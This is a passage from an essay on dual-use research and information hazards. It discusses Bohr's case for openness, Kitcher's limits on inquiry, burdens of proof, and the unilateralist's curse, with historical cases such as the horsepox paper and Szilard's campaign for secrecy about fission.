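*Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes memoranda Bohr had sent privately to American leaders. In July 1944 he warned President Roosevelt that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. Countries had begun to explore atomic weapons in secret partly because they feared being left behind. If secrecy continued after the war, each would have to guess what the others were building, and would have reason to assume the worst. Bohr concluded that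 only an agreement on international control could prevent a race, and that no state could trust such an agreement unless it could see what the others were doing.

In a memorandum of March 1945, Bohr called for universal access to full information about scientific discoveries and for international control of every major technical enterprise, including military ones. He wanted all states to disclose what they knew and to get a guarantee of common security in exchange for what they gave up, rather than have one country or one physicist publish alone. He did not put his views to the public until negotiations at the United Nations had failed.

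Bohr's argument for openness withstands the possibility of irreversible misuse better than any other, because it starts from that possibility. If secrecy makes nuclear war more likely, then extreme stakes are a reason against secrecy as well as against openness. But his argument supports openness about what states are building more strongly than openness about how to build it. Under his plan, sharing the methods was tolerable only because inspectors would control the materials, which he thought practicable because producing the materials for a bomb took a distinctive kind of industrial effort. Bohr extended his warning to medical science, which he said had created means of "extinguishing life on a terrifying scale", but a biological laboratory can be small and look like any other. Publishing a method of making a pandemic virus today would release the information without the inspections that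 were supposed to make sharing it safe.

Governments never adopted Bohr's proposal, so there is also no direct test of it. Bohr blamed the failure of the negotiations largely on a lack of confidence, which he expected openness to create. A sceptic could reply that states that distrust each other will not open their weapons plants. Bohr argued in a 1948 memorandum that even an offer of openness would help, because a government that refused it would seem to admit that its cause could not withstand scrutiny.

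### Liberty of inquiry and speech

The last argument is that people are entitled to investigate what they like and to say what they find, and that others may interfere only to prevent harm or to protect someone else's rights. On this view, gagging a scientist would wrong them even if the research led nowhere.

Almost nobody thinks this entitlement covers everything. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, imagines research showing that anyone could make an explosion far larger than Hiroshima from broccoli, bananas and bluefish. He thinks even people who want to keep moral judgements out of science would agree that the research must stop, but would add that the case is extreme and that the harms and benefits of nearly all research are too unpredictable to justify interference. Their usual position is close to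 what Douglas calls scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally appraising the likely uses. Anyone who makes an exception for the explosive has given up the strict form of that view.

Mill gives less support to unlimited freedom of research than people often assume. On Kitcher's reading, Mill cared most about the freedom of "pursuing our own good in our own way" without depriving others of theirs. He chiefly wanted to protect the opinions by which people direct their lives, such as religious beliefs, and a laboratory protocol is not one of these. Mill also allowed that circumstances can turn speech into an instigation to harm. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish a man who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

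The liberty argument therefore offers little protection for the operational details of a weapon, but much more for discussion of whether the research should happen, whether a government has exaggerated the danger, and who has been put at risk. People need to settle these questions to govern themselves, and a government that suppressed this discussion in the name of safety would be suppressing the sort of opinion Mill cared about.

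### The case for limits

Kitcher also argues, from Mill's principles, that scientists should leave some factual questions alone. His example is research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some valued role. Suppose the evidence is likely to be inconclusive, so that a careful judge would put the probability of the inegalitarian claim at about one half. Suppose also that old prejudices lead most people to treat such evidence as near proof of the claim. If the public comes to believe the claim, the group loses respect and public support. If the evidence goes the other way, the group's position hardly improves. The group can therefore expect only to lose from the research, so Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do it. In his view, neither a duty to seek the truth nor a right to free inquiry defeats this conclusion when the people the research harms are already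 worse off than everyone else.

Critics have mostly attacked his assumptions about how science deals with prejudice. Cordero (2005) argues in *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* that some of the key premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that open criticism can expose the biased assumptions behind such research, so the research need not be restricted. *Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism* adds that a scientific community needs members with diverse interests to avoid accepting a hypothesis merely because it suits someone.

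These replies may well succeed against Kitcher's example, but they do not help with weapons research. The harm he describes comes from people believing something the evidence does not support, which critics can challenge. A correct method for making a virus more lethal is dangerous because it works, and criticism might even improve it. Kitcher's concern with who bears the harm still applies, because researchers who publish a hazardous paper get most of the credit for it, while the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

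Kitcher does not conclude that the state should ban the research he condemns, because a ban would suggest to the public that officials were hiding an unwelcome truth and would let the researchers pose as heirs of Galileo. This objection is weaker for weapons research, because prohibiting a method does not make it work better, though it could still create an attention hazard. Kitcher is also pessimistic about leaving the matter to conscience, because the scientists most drawn to a subject are the most likely to persuade themselves that the argument against it does not apply to them. This worry seems to fit dangerous biology at least as well as his own example.

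The bioethicists Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe the dual-use problem as a conflict between promoting health and providing the means to kill innocent people. A scientist deciding whether to publish must weigh the risk of helping a murderer against the risk of failing the sick. Good intentions do not resolve this conflict, because the harm would come from what other people do with the work. Miller and Selgelid (2008), in a book of the same title, conclude that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harmful misuse is great. This modest conclusion is incompatible with treating freedom of research as absolute, because an absolute freedom would leave no dilemma to resolve.

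### Who has to prove what

A presumption of openness and an absolute right to publish lead to the same decision in ordinary cases, but they differ when someone produces strong evidence of danger. That evidence can justify withholding under the presumption, while an absolute right doesn't allow danger to count as a reason to withhold. Many people who speak of a right to free inquiry mean a weaker right that a sufficiently grave harm could outweigh, which here amounts to a presumption that is hard to defeat.

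| Rule | What has to be shown, and by whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| A right that nothing overrides | Nothing; the author may always publish | Publish |
| A presumption of openness | Whoever wants to withhold must show sufficient danger | Publish |
| A presumption of secrecy | Whoever wants to publish must show sufficient safety | Withhold |

Evidence about information hazards is usually inconclusive, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Kitcher would give free inquiry "the benefit of any doubt" and abandon a line of research only when its bad social consequences are clear. For science as a whole, the measured losses from secrecy support putting the burden on those who want to withhold information. A presumption of secrecy would require every author to prove that a paper was safe, which nobody can do, and would impose losses similar to those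 from wartime secrecy on a great deal of harmless work.

The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a paper will lead to 1,000 deaths and a 70% chance that it will save 100 lives. If the person who wants to withhold it must show that harm is more likely than not, the paper will be published, even though publication would cause 300 deaths and save 70 lives in expectation. The probability of an existential-scale harm will nearly always be far below one half, so under this standard such a risk would almost never override the presumption of openness. Accepting any conceivable danger as sufficient grounds for withholding would instead create a presumption of secrecy.

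A better standard would keep Navaie's demand for a written account of who could do the harm and how, and also require anyone who wants to withhold information to show that the expected harm of releasing it is clearly greater than the expected benefit. This is compatible with Kitcher's rule, because a gamble can be clearly bad even when disaster is unlikely. The standard would allow withholding in his kitchen explosive example, but it will be hard to apply in most cases, since the evidence that a result is dangerous may be dangerous too. A holder may have to make the case to a confidential panel, and the public then has to trust the panel's word that someone met the burden.

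The voting rules of the wartime patent system show how an institution can put the burden of proof on those who favor openness without announcing it. Four agencies reviewed applications, and a single recommendation was enough to make an invention secret. To lift an order early, the agency that proposed it needed the agreement of the other three. An official admitted in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play safe and leave the order in place. In one agency's records, Gross found only 311 early releases among 4,837 orders.

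Congress moved some of the burden back to the government in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which let inventors appeal secrecy orders and made each order expire after a year unless an agency asked to renew it. A 1985 US policy similarly leaves fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. An expiry date means the agency has to act to keep an order in force, but it can renew the order out of the same caution that led it to ask for one. The yearly review therefore tests whether secrecy is still needed only if the agency has to justify the renewal to someone else.

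## Why many independent judges release too much: the unilateralist's curse

When several scientists know of a dangerous result, any one of them can usually publish it, and the others cannot take it back. Under the wartime patent system, by contrast, any one of four agencies could make an invention secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publication might help someone build a weapon, or help others prepare a defence. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

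Everyone in this story means well, and the group's average judgement may be quite accurate. The result still gets out because the outcome depends on whoever takes the most favourable view of publishing. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises in what Bostrom and colleagues call a unilateralist situation, where each member of a group can take an action, or block it, whatever the others think.

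The unilateralist's curse takes its name from what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the highest bidder has probably overestimated the oil and may well pay more than the field is worth. The problem gets worse as the number of bidders grows.

### The model

Suppose N people know a result and each can publish it. Publication has a true value V, which is positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows V. Each person's estimate equals V plus a random error, and each publishes if their estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and nobody leans toward optimism or pessimism.

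A person therefore publishes if the error is greater than −V. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. One person stays silent with probability F(−V), and all N stay silent with probability F(−V)^N. The result comes out unless everyone stays silent, so the probability of publication is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If a harmful result has V = −1 and people's errors in estimating V follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person working alone would publish it 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of them will publish is 29.2% with two people, 49.9% with four, 57.8% with five and 96.8% with twenty. The chance rises even though each person is no more careless, because a larger group has more chances for somebody to make a large enough mistake.

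If five people take a majority vote instead, they publish the harmful result only 3.1% of the time, because at least three of them have to make the same mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. If judges are right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge, and it becomes more reliable as judges are added. But if each member can act alone, adding people makes a mistaken release more likely.

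Giving everyone a veto makes the group withhold too much instead of releasing too much. In the mirror case, a result is useful (V = +1) and any of five people can block it. Each of them wrongly thinks it harmful 15.9% of the time, so the group blocks it 57.8% of the time. If each of four patent agencies had misjudged 15.9% of harmless inventions, about half of those inventions would have become secret.

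| Who decides | Chance of publishing a harmful result (V = −1) | Chance of withholding a useful result (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any of five can publish | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any of five can block | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| A majority of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The average of five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These figures depend on how large V is compared with the errors. If V were −3 and the errors stayed the same, five people acting separately would publish less than 1% of the time. The curse can still apply to the worst hazards, because they are mostly small chances of enormous harm rather than obvious catastrophes. Careful people can disagree about such a chance by a factor of a thousand, so their errors can be as large as the harm. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on these risks, so each person's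 estimate depends heavily on a theoretical model, and different people reach very different views.

Scientists in one field read the same papers and often share the same blind spots, so their errors may not be independent. Shared errors weaken both the curse and majority voting as a remedy. Suppose that half the variance in each person's error comes from a source common to all five. The chance that at least one of them publishes the harmful result falls from 57.8% to about 41%, because their mistakes are more likely to coincide. But the chance that a majority makes the mistake rises from 3.1% to about 11%. If the errors were identical, both figures would be 15.9%, the same as for one person.

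### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. The principle covers blocking as well as publishing, so a reviewer with a veto should be slower to use it. They describe how people can follow the principle by pooling what they know, correcting their own estimates, or deferring to a rule or a vote.

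#### Pooling information

Pooling is the most accurate method in the model. If five people average their estimates and abide by the result, they publish the harmful finding 1.3% of the time. This is better than a majority vote, which ignores how strongly each person feels. In practice, people may still disagree after hearing the same facts, or may be unable to find one another. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He first decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb.

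Pooling information can also be risky, because the information may itself be the hazard. Suppose for simplicity that Lind, the virologist in the earlier example, is the only person who knows her result. In the model, she has a 15.9% chance of wrongly publishing it. If she sends the data to four colleagues and all five then act on their own estimates, the chance of a wrongful release rises to 57.8%. It falls to 1.3% only if all five agree to be bound by the group's answer. Asking for advice is therefore safer if the advisers agree to this before they see the data.

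Lind could also ask for help by describing the kind of result and the kind of danger but leaving out the change that produced the result. Her colleagues would make less accurate estimates, but they would also have less to release. Consulting colleagues before the experiment, as Esvelt recommended, leaves much less to leak, although even a plan can contain a dangerous idea.

#### Correcting one's own estimate

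People who cannot communicate can still allow for the curse. A scientist who wants to publish can reason that the decision matters only if everybody else stays silent, since otherwise the result comes out anyway. But if everybody else stays silent, they probably all think less well of publishing. The scientist should therefore judge the value of publishing on the assumption that this favourable estimate is the highest in the group. Careful bidders at auctions do the same, and offer less than they think an item is worth.

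Bostrom and colleagues calculated how large the correction should be when the values of possible publications are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each person's estimate have the same spread. One person alone should publish whenever the estimate is above zero. With two people, each should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. When four people use this threshold instead of zero, the chance that at least one of them publishes a result worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. However, they all withhold a result worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happened before.

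The forum essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* treats the reasoning as a game and shows that a group of fully rational people would not all act on their first impressions, because each would draw conclusions from the others' silence. They would not all stay silent regardless of their impressions either, because others could then learn nothing from their silence, and anyone with a favourable impression would have reason to publish. In one stable outcome, people with an unfavourable impression stay silent and those with a favourable one publish only some of the time.

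In the essay's example, fifteen scientists each judge a paper correctly 75% of the time. The paper is as likely to be useful as harmful, and publishing a harmful paper is as serious a mistake as withholding a useful one. If all the scientists acted on their impressions, they would publish a harmful paper 98.7% of the time. They do much better if they correct rationally for this. In the stable outcome, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. The group then publishes a harmful paper 43% of the time and fails to publish a useful one 18% of the time. A majority vote does far better still, making each mistake less than 2% of the time.

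Real people also tend to correct too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a laboratory experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, in which buyers made offers to a seller who knew more about the item than they did. In one version, buyers who ignored what the seller's acceptance implied about the item would bid too high, and the average bid was 3.78 when the best bid was about 3.00. In another, the same neglect would make them bid too low, and the average was 0.74 when the best bid was about 1.00. In a third, it made no difference, and bids were almost exactly right. This pattern suggests that people had trouble with this inference and were not simply reckless. Experience may help, since *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. But companies can learn from many auctions,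 while few scientists face more than one decision about a catastrophic hazard.

*It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some were members of the public playing games for money, and others were elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responding to scenarios. Participants shared a goal but had different information about whether an action would serve it. They often acted when their own information made the action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes held them back from actions that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often, but the fear of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act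 and they knew the stakes were high. A few scientists who understand that they hold a catastrophic secret may therefore be more careful than the simple model implies, but this fear won't restrain a large field whose members don't recognise the danger.

#### Deferring to a rule or a vote

The last method changes what people do without changing their opinions. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule works to some extent. If a group agrees that only its tallest member may decide, a harmful result worth −1 is released 15.9% of the time, however large the group is. Nobody would accept such a rule, and it gives no protection if the tallest member has poor judgement, but it shows that much of the curse comes from the number of people who can act.

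A more sensible rule is to follow existing laws and customs if they would remove the curse. Where none exist, people can set up a procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. A group can also take a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to predict its result and act only if they expect a majority to approve. This helps even when the predictions are imperfect, provided the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic.

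Each of these arrangements applies only to the people who accept it. Even if every scientist obeys national law, the country with the most favourable view of a technology may allow it first, so the same problem recurs between governments.

### The horsepox paper

In January 2018, *PLOS One* published a paper by a University of Alberta team that had synthesized horsepox. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but there was concern that someone could make smallpox in the same way. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked whether the work was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lewis also led the paper on biotechnology hazards that supplied the tests for judging disclosure.

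*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) quotes a thought experiment in which 100 scientists consider whether to synthesise horsepox. All of them are impartial, and each would do it only if it seemed good for humanity on balance. The virus remains unmade only if all 100 decide against it. If the project is in fact harmful and each scientist has only a 1% chance of misjudging it, there is a 63% chance that at least one goes ahead.

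The same logic applies to journals, because an author needs only one acceptance. According to Lentzos, two leading journals, whatever their reasons, turned the paper down before *PLOS One* accepted it. If three journals each had a 15.9% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, the chance that at least one did so would be 40%.

The official checks that might have pooled these judgements did not apply. The US policy on dual-use research did not list horsepox and covered only government-funded work, and this experiment was funded by Tonix, a pharmaceutical company in New York. A committee at *PLOS* reviewed the paper for security and concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Several outside experts disagreed after reading the published paper.

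The scientists who did the experiments, Ryan Noyce and David Evans, rejected the suggestion that they had acted without oversight. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), they report that they told the World Health Organization about their research interests, obtained every institutional approval they needed and commissioned a legal review. Four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request, and they used the advice in the final version. They also argue that talented scientists could already find the relevant knowledge in earlier publications, and that anyone without advanced training and good facilities would still find the work very difficult. They hoped that horsepox might make a safer smallpox vaccine, and thought the techniques could help develop treatments for cancer and malaria. In their view, governments should control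 dangerous viruses rather than the technology, because attempts to hold back technology have always failed.

This is a serious reply to the charge of acting alone, because the consultations meant that the decision did not rest only on the team's first impressions. However, the virus already existed when the federal agencies evaluated the paper, and the account mentions no earlier stage at which other virologists could have decided as a group that nobody should make it. If many scientists already had the knowledge, experts learned less from the paper, but more people were also in a position to do the work, which makes the curse stronger.

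Informed people disagreed about whether the work was worth doing. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* (DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall) concluded that making such viruses would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. The model predicts that, given such disagreement, a team more optimistic than most of its peers would go ahead.

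But it is hard to show that this is what happened. Nobody knows how many other teams had seriously considered the project and rejected it. If hardly any had, the Alberta team might not have been unusually optimistic, only the first to try. There was also a commercial motive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held the only known natural samples and would not let the team use them commercially, while synthesis gave the company a virus it was free to sell. In the model, everyone acts for the common good. A company with a product in view might go ahead even if it made no error about the public interest, and reminding it of the curse would then do little. Horsepox is therefore more useful as an illustration of the danger of leaving such decisions to separate teams than as proof that the curse caused this one.

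Lentzos goes further, and wants researchers, funders and publishers to decide collectively and to prove that a project is not dangerous before it goes ahead. The model supports collective decisions but not the demand for proof of safety, which amounts to a presumption of secrecy.

Attention to the problem also faded quickly. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, wrote that nobody seemed to have noticed.

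### The record of dissenters

Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries wanted them to stop, which is awkward for the principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, concedes that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. The paper admits that this is embarrassing.

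It offers several replies. People may remember the dissenters who were right better than the ones who did damage. Few people now celebrate Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and started a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. Past scholars may also have been much too deferential, so that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. Removing the curse without also removing the deference would then have made things worse. Finally, acting alone may have been a bad bet that happened to turn out well. If all the scientists who acted alone were in effect making the same bet, that new knowledge does more good than harm, their many successes count as only one win.

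The reply about deference is the most useful, because anyone applying the principle can check it against present conditions. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that modern science has little bias against acting alone, since it gives prizes and honours to people who publish something original first. That seems right for publishing results, but less clearly so for criticising a powerful employer or a senior colleague, where the pressure to conform is still strong.

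The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that pressure to conform exists almost everywhere. People follow the crowd, stay loyal to their friends and punish dissenters. Finding a better way of doing anything is already hard, and a general principle of conformity would make it harder. The essay lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom.

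These examples do not really test the model, though. Schindler and Tubman were not members of a group that shared a goal and disagreed about how to reach it. They were opposing people with very different aims, and the principle never required them to defer to those people. The essay is more persuasive about ordinary research. Suppose nine results in ten are worth +1 and the tenth is worth −1. If any of five people can publish, the average value per result is 0.84, which is better than the 0.74 from a single gatekeeper and almost as good as the 0.87 from a majority vote.

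The comparison changes if the harmful result is ten times worse and people's errors about it are also ten times larger, so that they misjudge it just as often. Letting anyone publish then gives an average of only 0.32, compared with 0.60 when one person decides and 0.84 when a majority does. The freedom to publish that serves most of science well therefore does much more harm when a few results are very dangerous and hard to recognise.

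The essay allows for such an exception, accepting that caution is right when people share weapons technology. But it says that the harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. The horsepox dispute counts against both claims. Well-informed specialists disagreed about how dangerous the paper was, and the people who published it were legitimate scientists hoping to make a vaccine.

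One commenter on the essay also questions how much we can learn about present inventions from past ones. If one inventor had not built the machine gun, someone else would have built it a little later, so acting alone mostly affected the timing. Delay matters more for an invention that could end civilisation, because a few extra years might give people time to prepare. Another commenter replies that every age has thought its own technology exceptional. Both points are fair, but the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence here, as it was for the mousepox paper.

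### Ellsberg and the choice of voters

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a harder case. The papers were a secret US government history of the Vietnam War that revealed how hopeless the military situation was. Most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among everyone able to leak them, he would have kept quiet, and the public would not have learned what its government knew.

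Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imaginary vote could include more people, and many citizens would probably have wanted the documents released. Commenters on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* add that many of the officials who stayed silent had taken part in the conduct the documents exposed. A vote among them would have reflected their own interests rather than independent estimates of the common good.

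Widening the vote is easy to imagine for the Pentagon Papers and much harder for a dangerous virus, because nobody can put the details to the public without releasing them. The 2013 paper by Bostrom and colleagues suggests that the experts could instead imagine that everyone knew the secret, and ask whether a majority would then vote to release it in the real world, where most people do not know it. Ellsberg could answer this fairly confidently, because people generally want to know whether their government has misled them about a war. A virologist would have to guess how millions of people would weigh a technical risk that specialists dispute, and would probably assume that most of them shared the virologist's own view.

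The whistleblower objection is therefore strong when the secret concerns what powerful people have done, but weak when it is a method of causing mass death. A disclosure can involve both, as when *The Progressive* magazine published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979 to protest against nuclear secrecy. But someone who wants to expose a reckless weapons programme can usually reveal that it exists, who approved it and what went wrong without giving instructions for repeating its work.

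Limiting the vote to people who could publish causes problems even within science. Some virologists may have stayed out of a dangerous line of research because they thought nobody should pursue it. They would have no vote, and the electorate would consist largely of people who had already decided that the work was worthwhile. There is also a case for excluding some people who could publish. If five laboratories hold a vote and one intends to publish whatever the result, the other four might reasonably refuse to count its vote, since the decision would bind only them.

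Majorities can also be less informative than they look. Another comment on the forum essay describes a population in which nine-tenths of people take their opinions from the same teacher. Whatever the teacher believes will win every vote, although it is only one opinion. The remaining tenth, who follow many different teachers, may provide better evidence if they all independently agree. The commenter concludes that people should "think unilaterally" and "act multilaterally". This is close to the advice of Bostrom and colleagues, and it addresses the danger that scientists who defer to a vote when they act will also stop forming their own opinions. Their errors would then become correlated, making the vote less reliable.

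The 2013 paper also raises the objection that conformity makes powerful groups stronger. A criminal cartel holds together more easily if none of its bosses will break ranks alone, and society is better off when one does. A laboratory or ministry whose staff never disclose anything without their colleagues' approval will also find it easier to conceal accidents as well as dangerous methods. Imagining how outsiders would vote helps only if the staff think to do it. It seems safer to apply the principle only to hazardous details and leave people free to report negligence and misconduct on their own judgement.

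### Where institutions already correct for the curse

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks society often deals with the problem already. Suppose a researcher's computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Many other people are running similar searches, so the researcher who puts a molecule forward may well have overestimated it. The researcher should almost certainly put it forward anyway, because a long series of later tests is meant to catch bad drugs. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but a market economy benefits from people who try ideas that nearly everyone else thinks are worthless. Countries that want to change the climate or control pollution usually end up in long negotiations, where they have to compare their estimates.

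He argues that the curse matters most where these protections are missing, and he names three such areas: small risks of extreme harm, activities that governments regulate badly, and new technologies, including future artificial intelligence, that governments have not yet learned to regulate. A hazardous biological result can belong to all three. It also lacks the safeguard in the malaria example, because a published method reaches everyone at once, while a drug candidate must first pass through years of trials.

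Review before publication can replace those trials only if the reviewers can notice what the researchers missed. Armstrong writes that when critics challenged experiments that altered flu viruses, the scientists relied on internal reviews, on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own, and on general arguments for pursuing knowledge. These methods developed to handle ordinary research problems, and he sees no reason to expect them to work for rare disasters. If the specialists on a panel all depend on the same kind of research, they may share most of their errors, and the panel would then be little more reliable than one specialist deciding alone.

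## What a person who holds dangerous knowledge should do

In early 1939 nobody reviewed physics papers for security, so a physicist who thought a result was dangerous had to persuade colleagues one at a time not to publish it. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to do this with research on nuclear fission. He had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, when he realised that if a particle striking an atom released two more, each could strike another atom, and the process could release enormous energy.

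In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart describes how Szilard proposed as early as 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. He had also patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, but colleagues suspected he wanted to profit from it.

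### Szilard's campaign

News that neutrons could split uranium atoms reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later said they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

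On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris he believed was also working on fission. He said only that it might be necessary to prevent publication, and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed to do so. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about other matters and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot-Curie more firmly that nothing should be published if a chain reaction looked possible.

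By then Szilard had more support. German troops had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and the Columbia physicists had found the neutrons too. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold back the Columbia papers. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay them. At the end of March another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a full plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

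The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot-Curie still decided to publish.

Weart found several other reasons in the French physicists' later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group needed to be first in order to raise money for research on nuclear power. They could not believe everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway, and thought a bomb was many years away. They were right about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody yet knew of plutonium or had seriously considered separating out uranium's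 rare fissionable form.

The Columbia group then released its own papers. In April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin.

### Breit's committee

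Szilard kept asking scientists individually to withhold their work. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and in April he persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. When he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, also asked Fermi to keep it secret. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, and he too agreed to wait. The US government offered no help, and at a meeting in April an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

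This piecemeal approach failed in June, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process. They had not seen its connection with fission, and nobody had asked them not to publish. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a friend of Szilard's, had meanwhile found a better method. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and persuaded one of its committees to take up the problem. As chairman of a new subcommittee, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. The members read the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few trusted researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original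 dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled publication of all American fission research.

In Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled naming the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also said he left Szilard off the list of advisers because some people were prejudiced against him.

Breit succeeded partly because he had an official position and a procedure that reached authors Szilard had never heard of. He also asked at a better time, when the German army was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier. At least some authors later received the credit they had been promised. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical Review* eventually printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery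 of plutonium.

American silence also helped convince Soviet physicists that America was developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the Soviet scientist Igor Golovin recalling that Americans did not respond at all to an important Soviet discovery about uranium.

### The graphite measurements

Many people have thought that withholding Fermi's carbon measurement misled Germany. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. In 1976 Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

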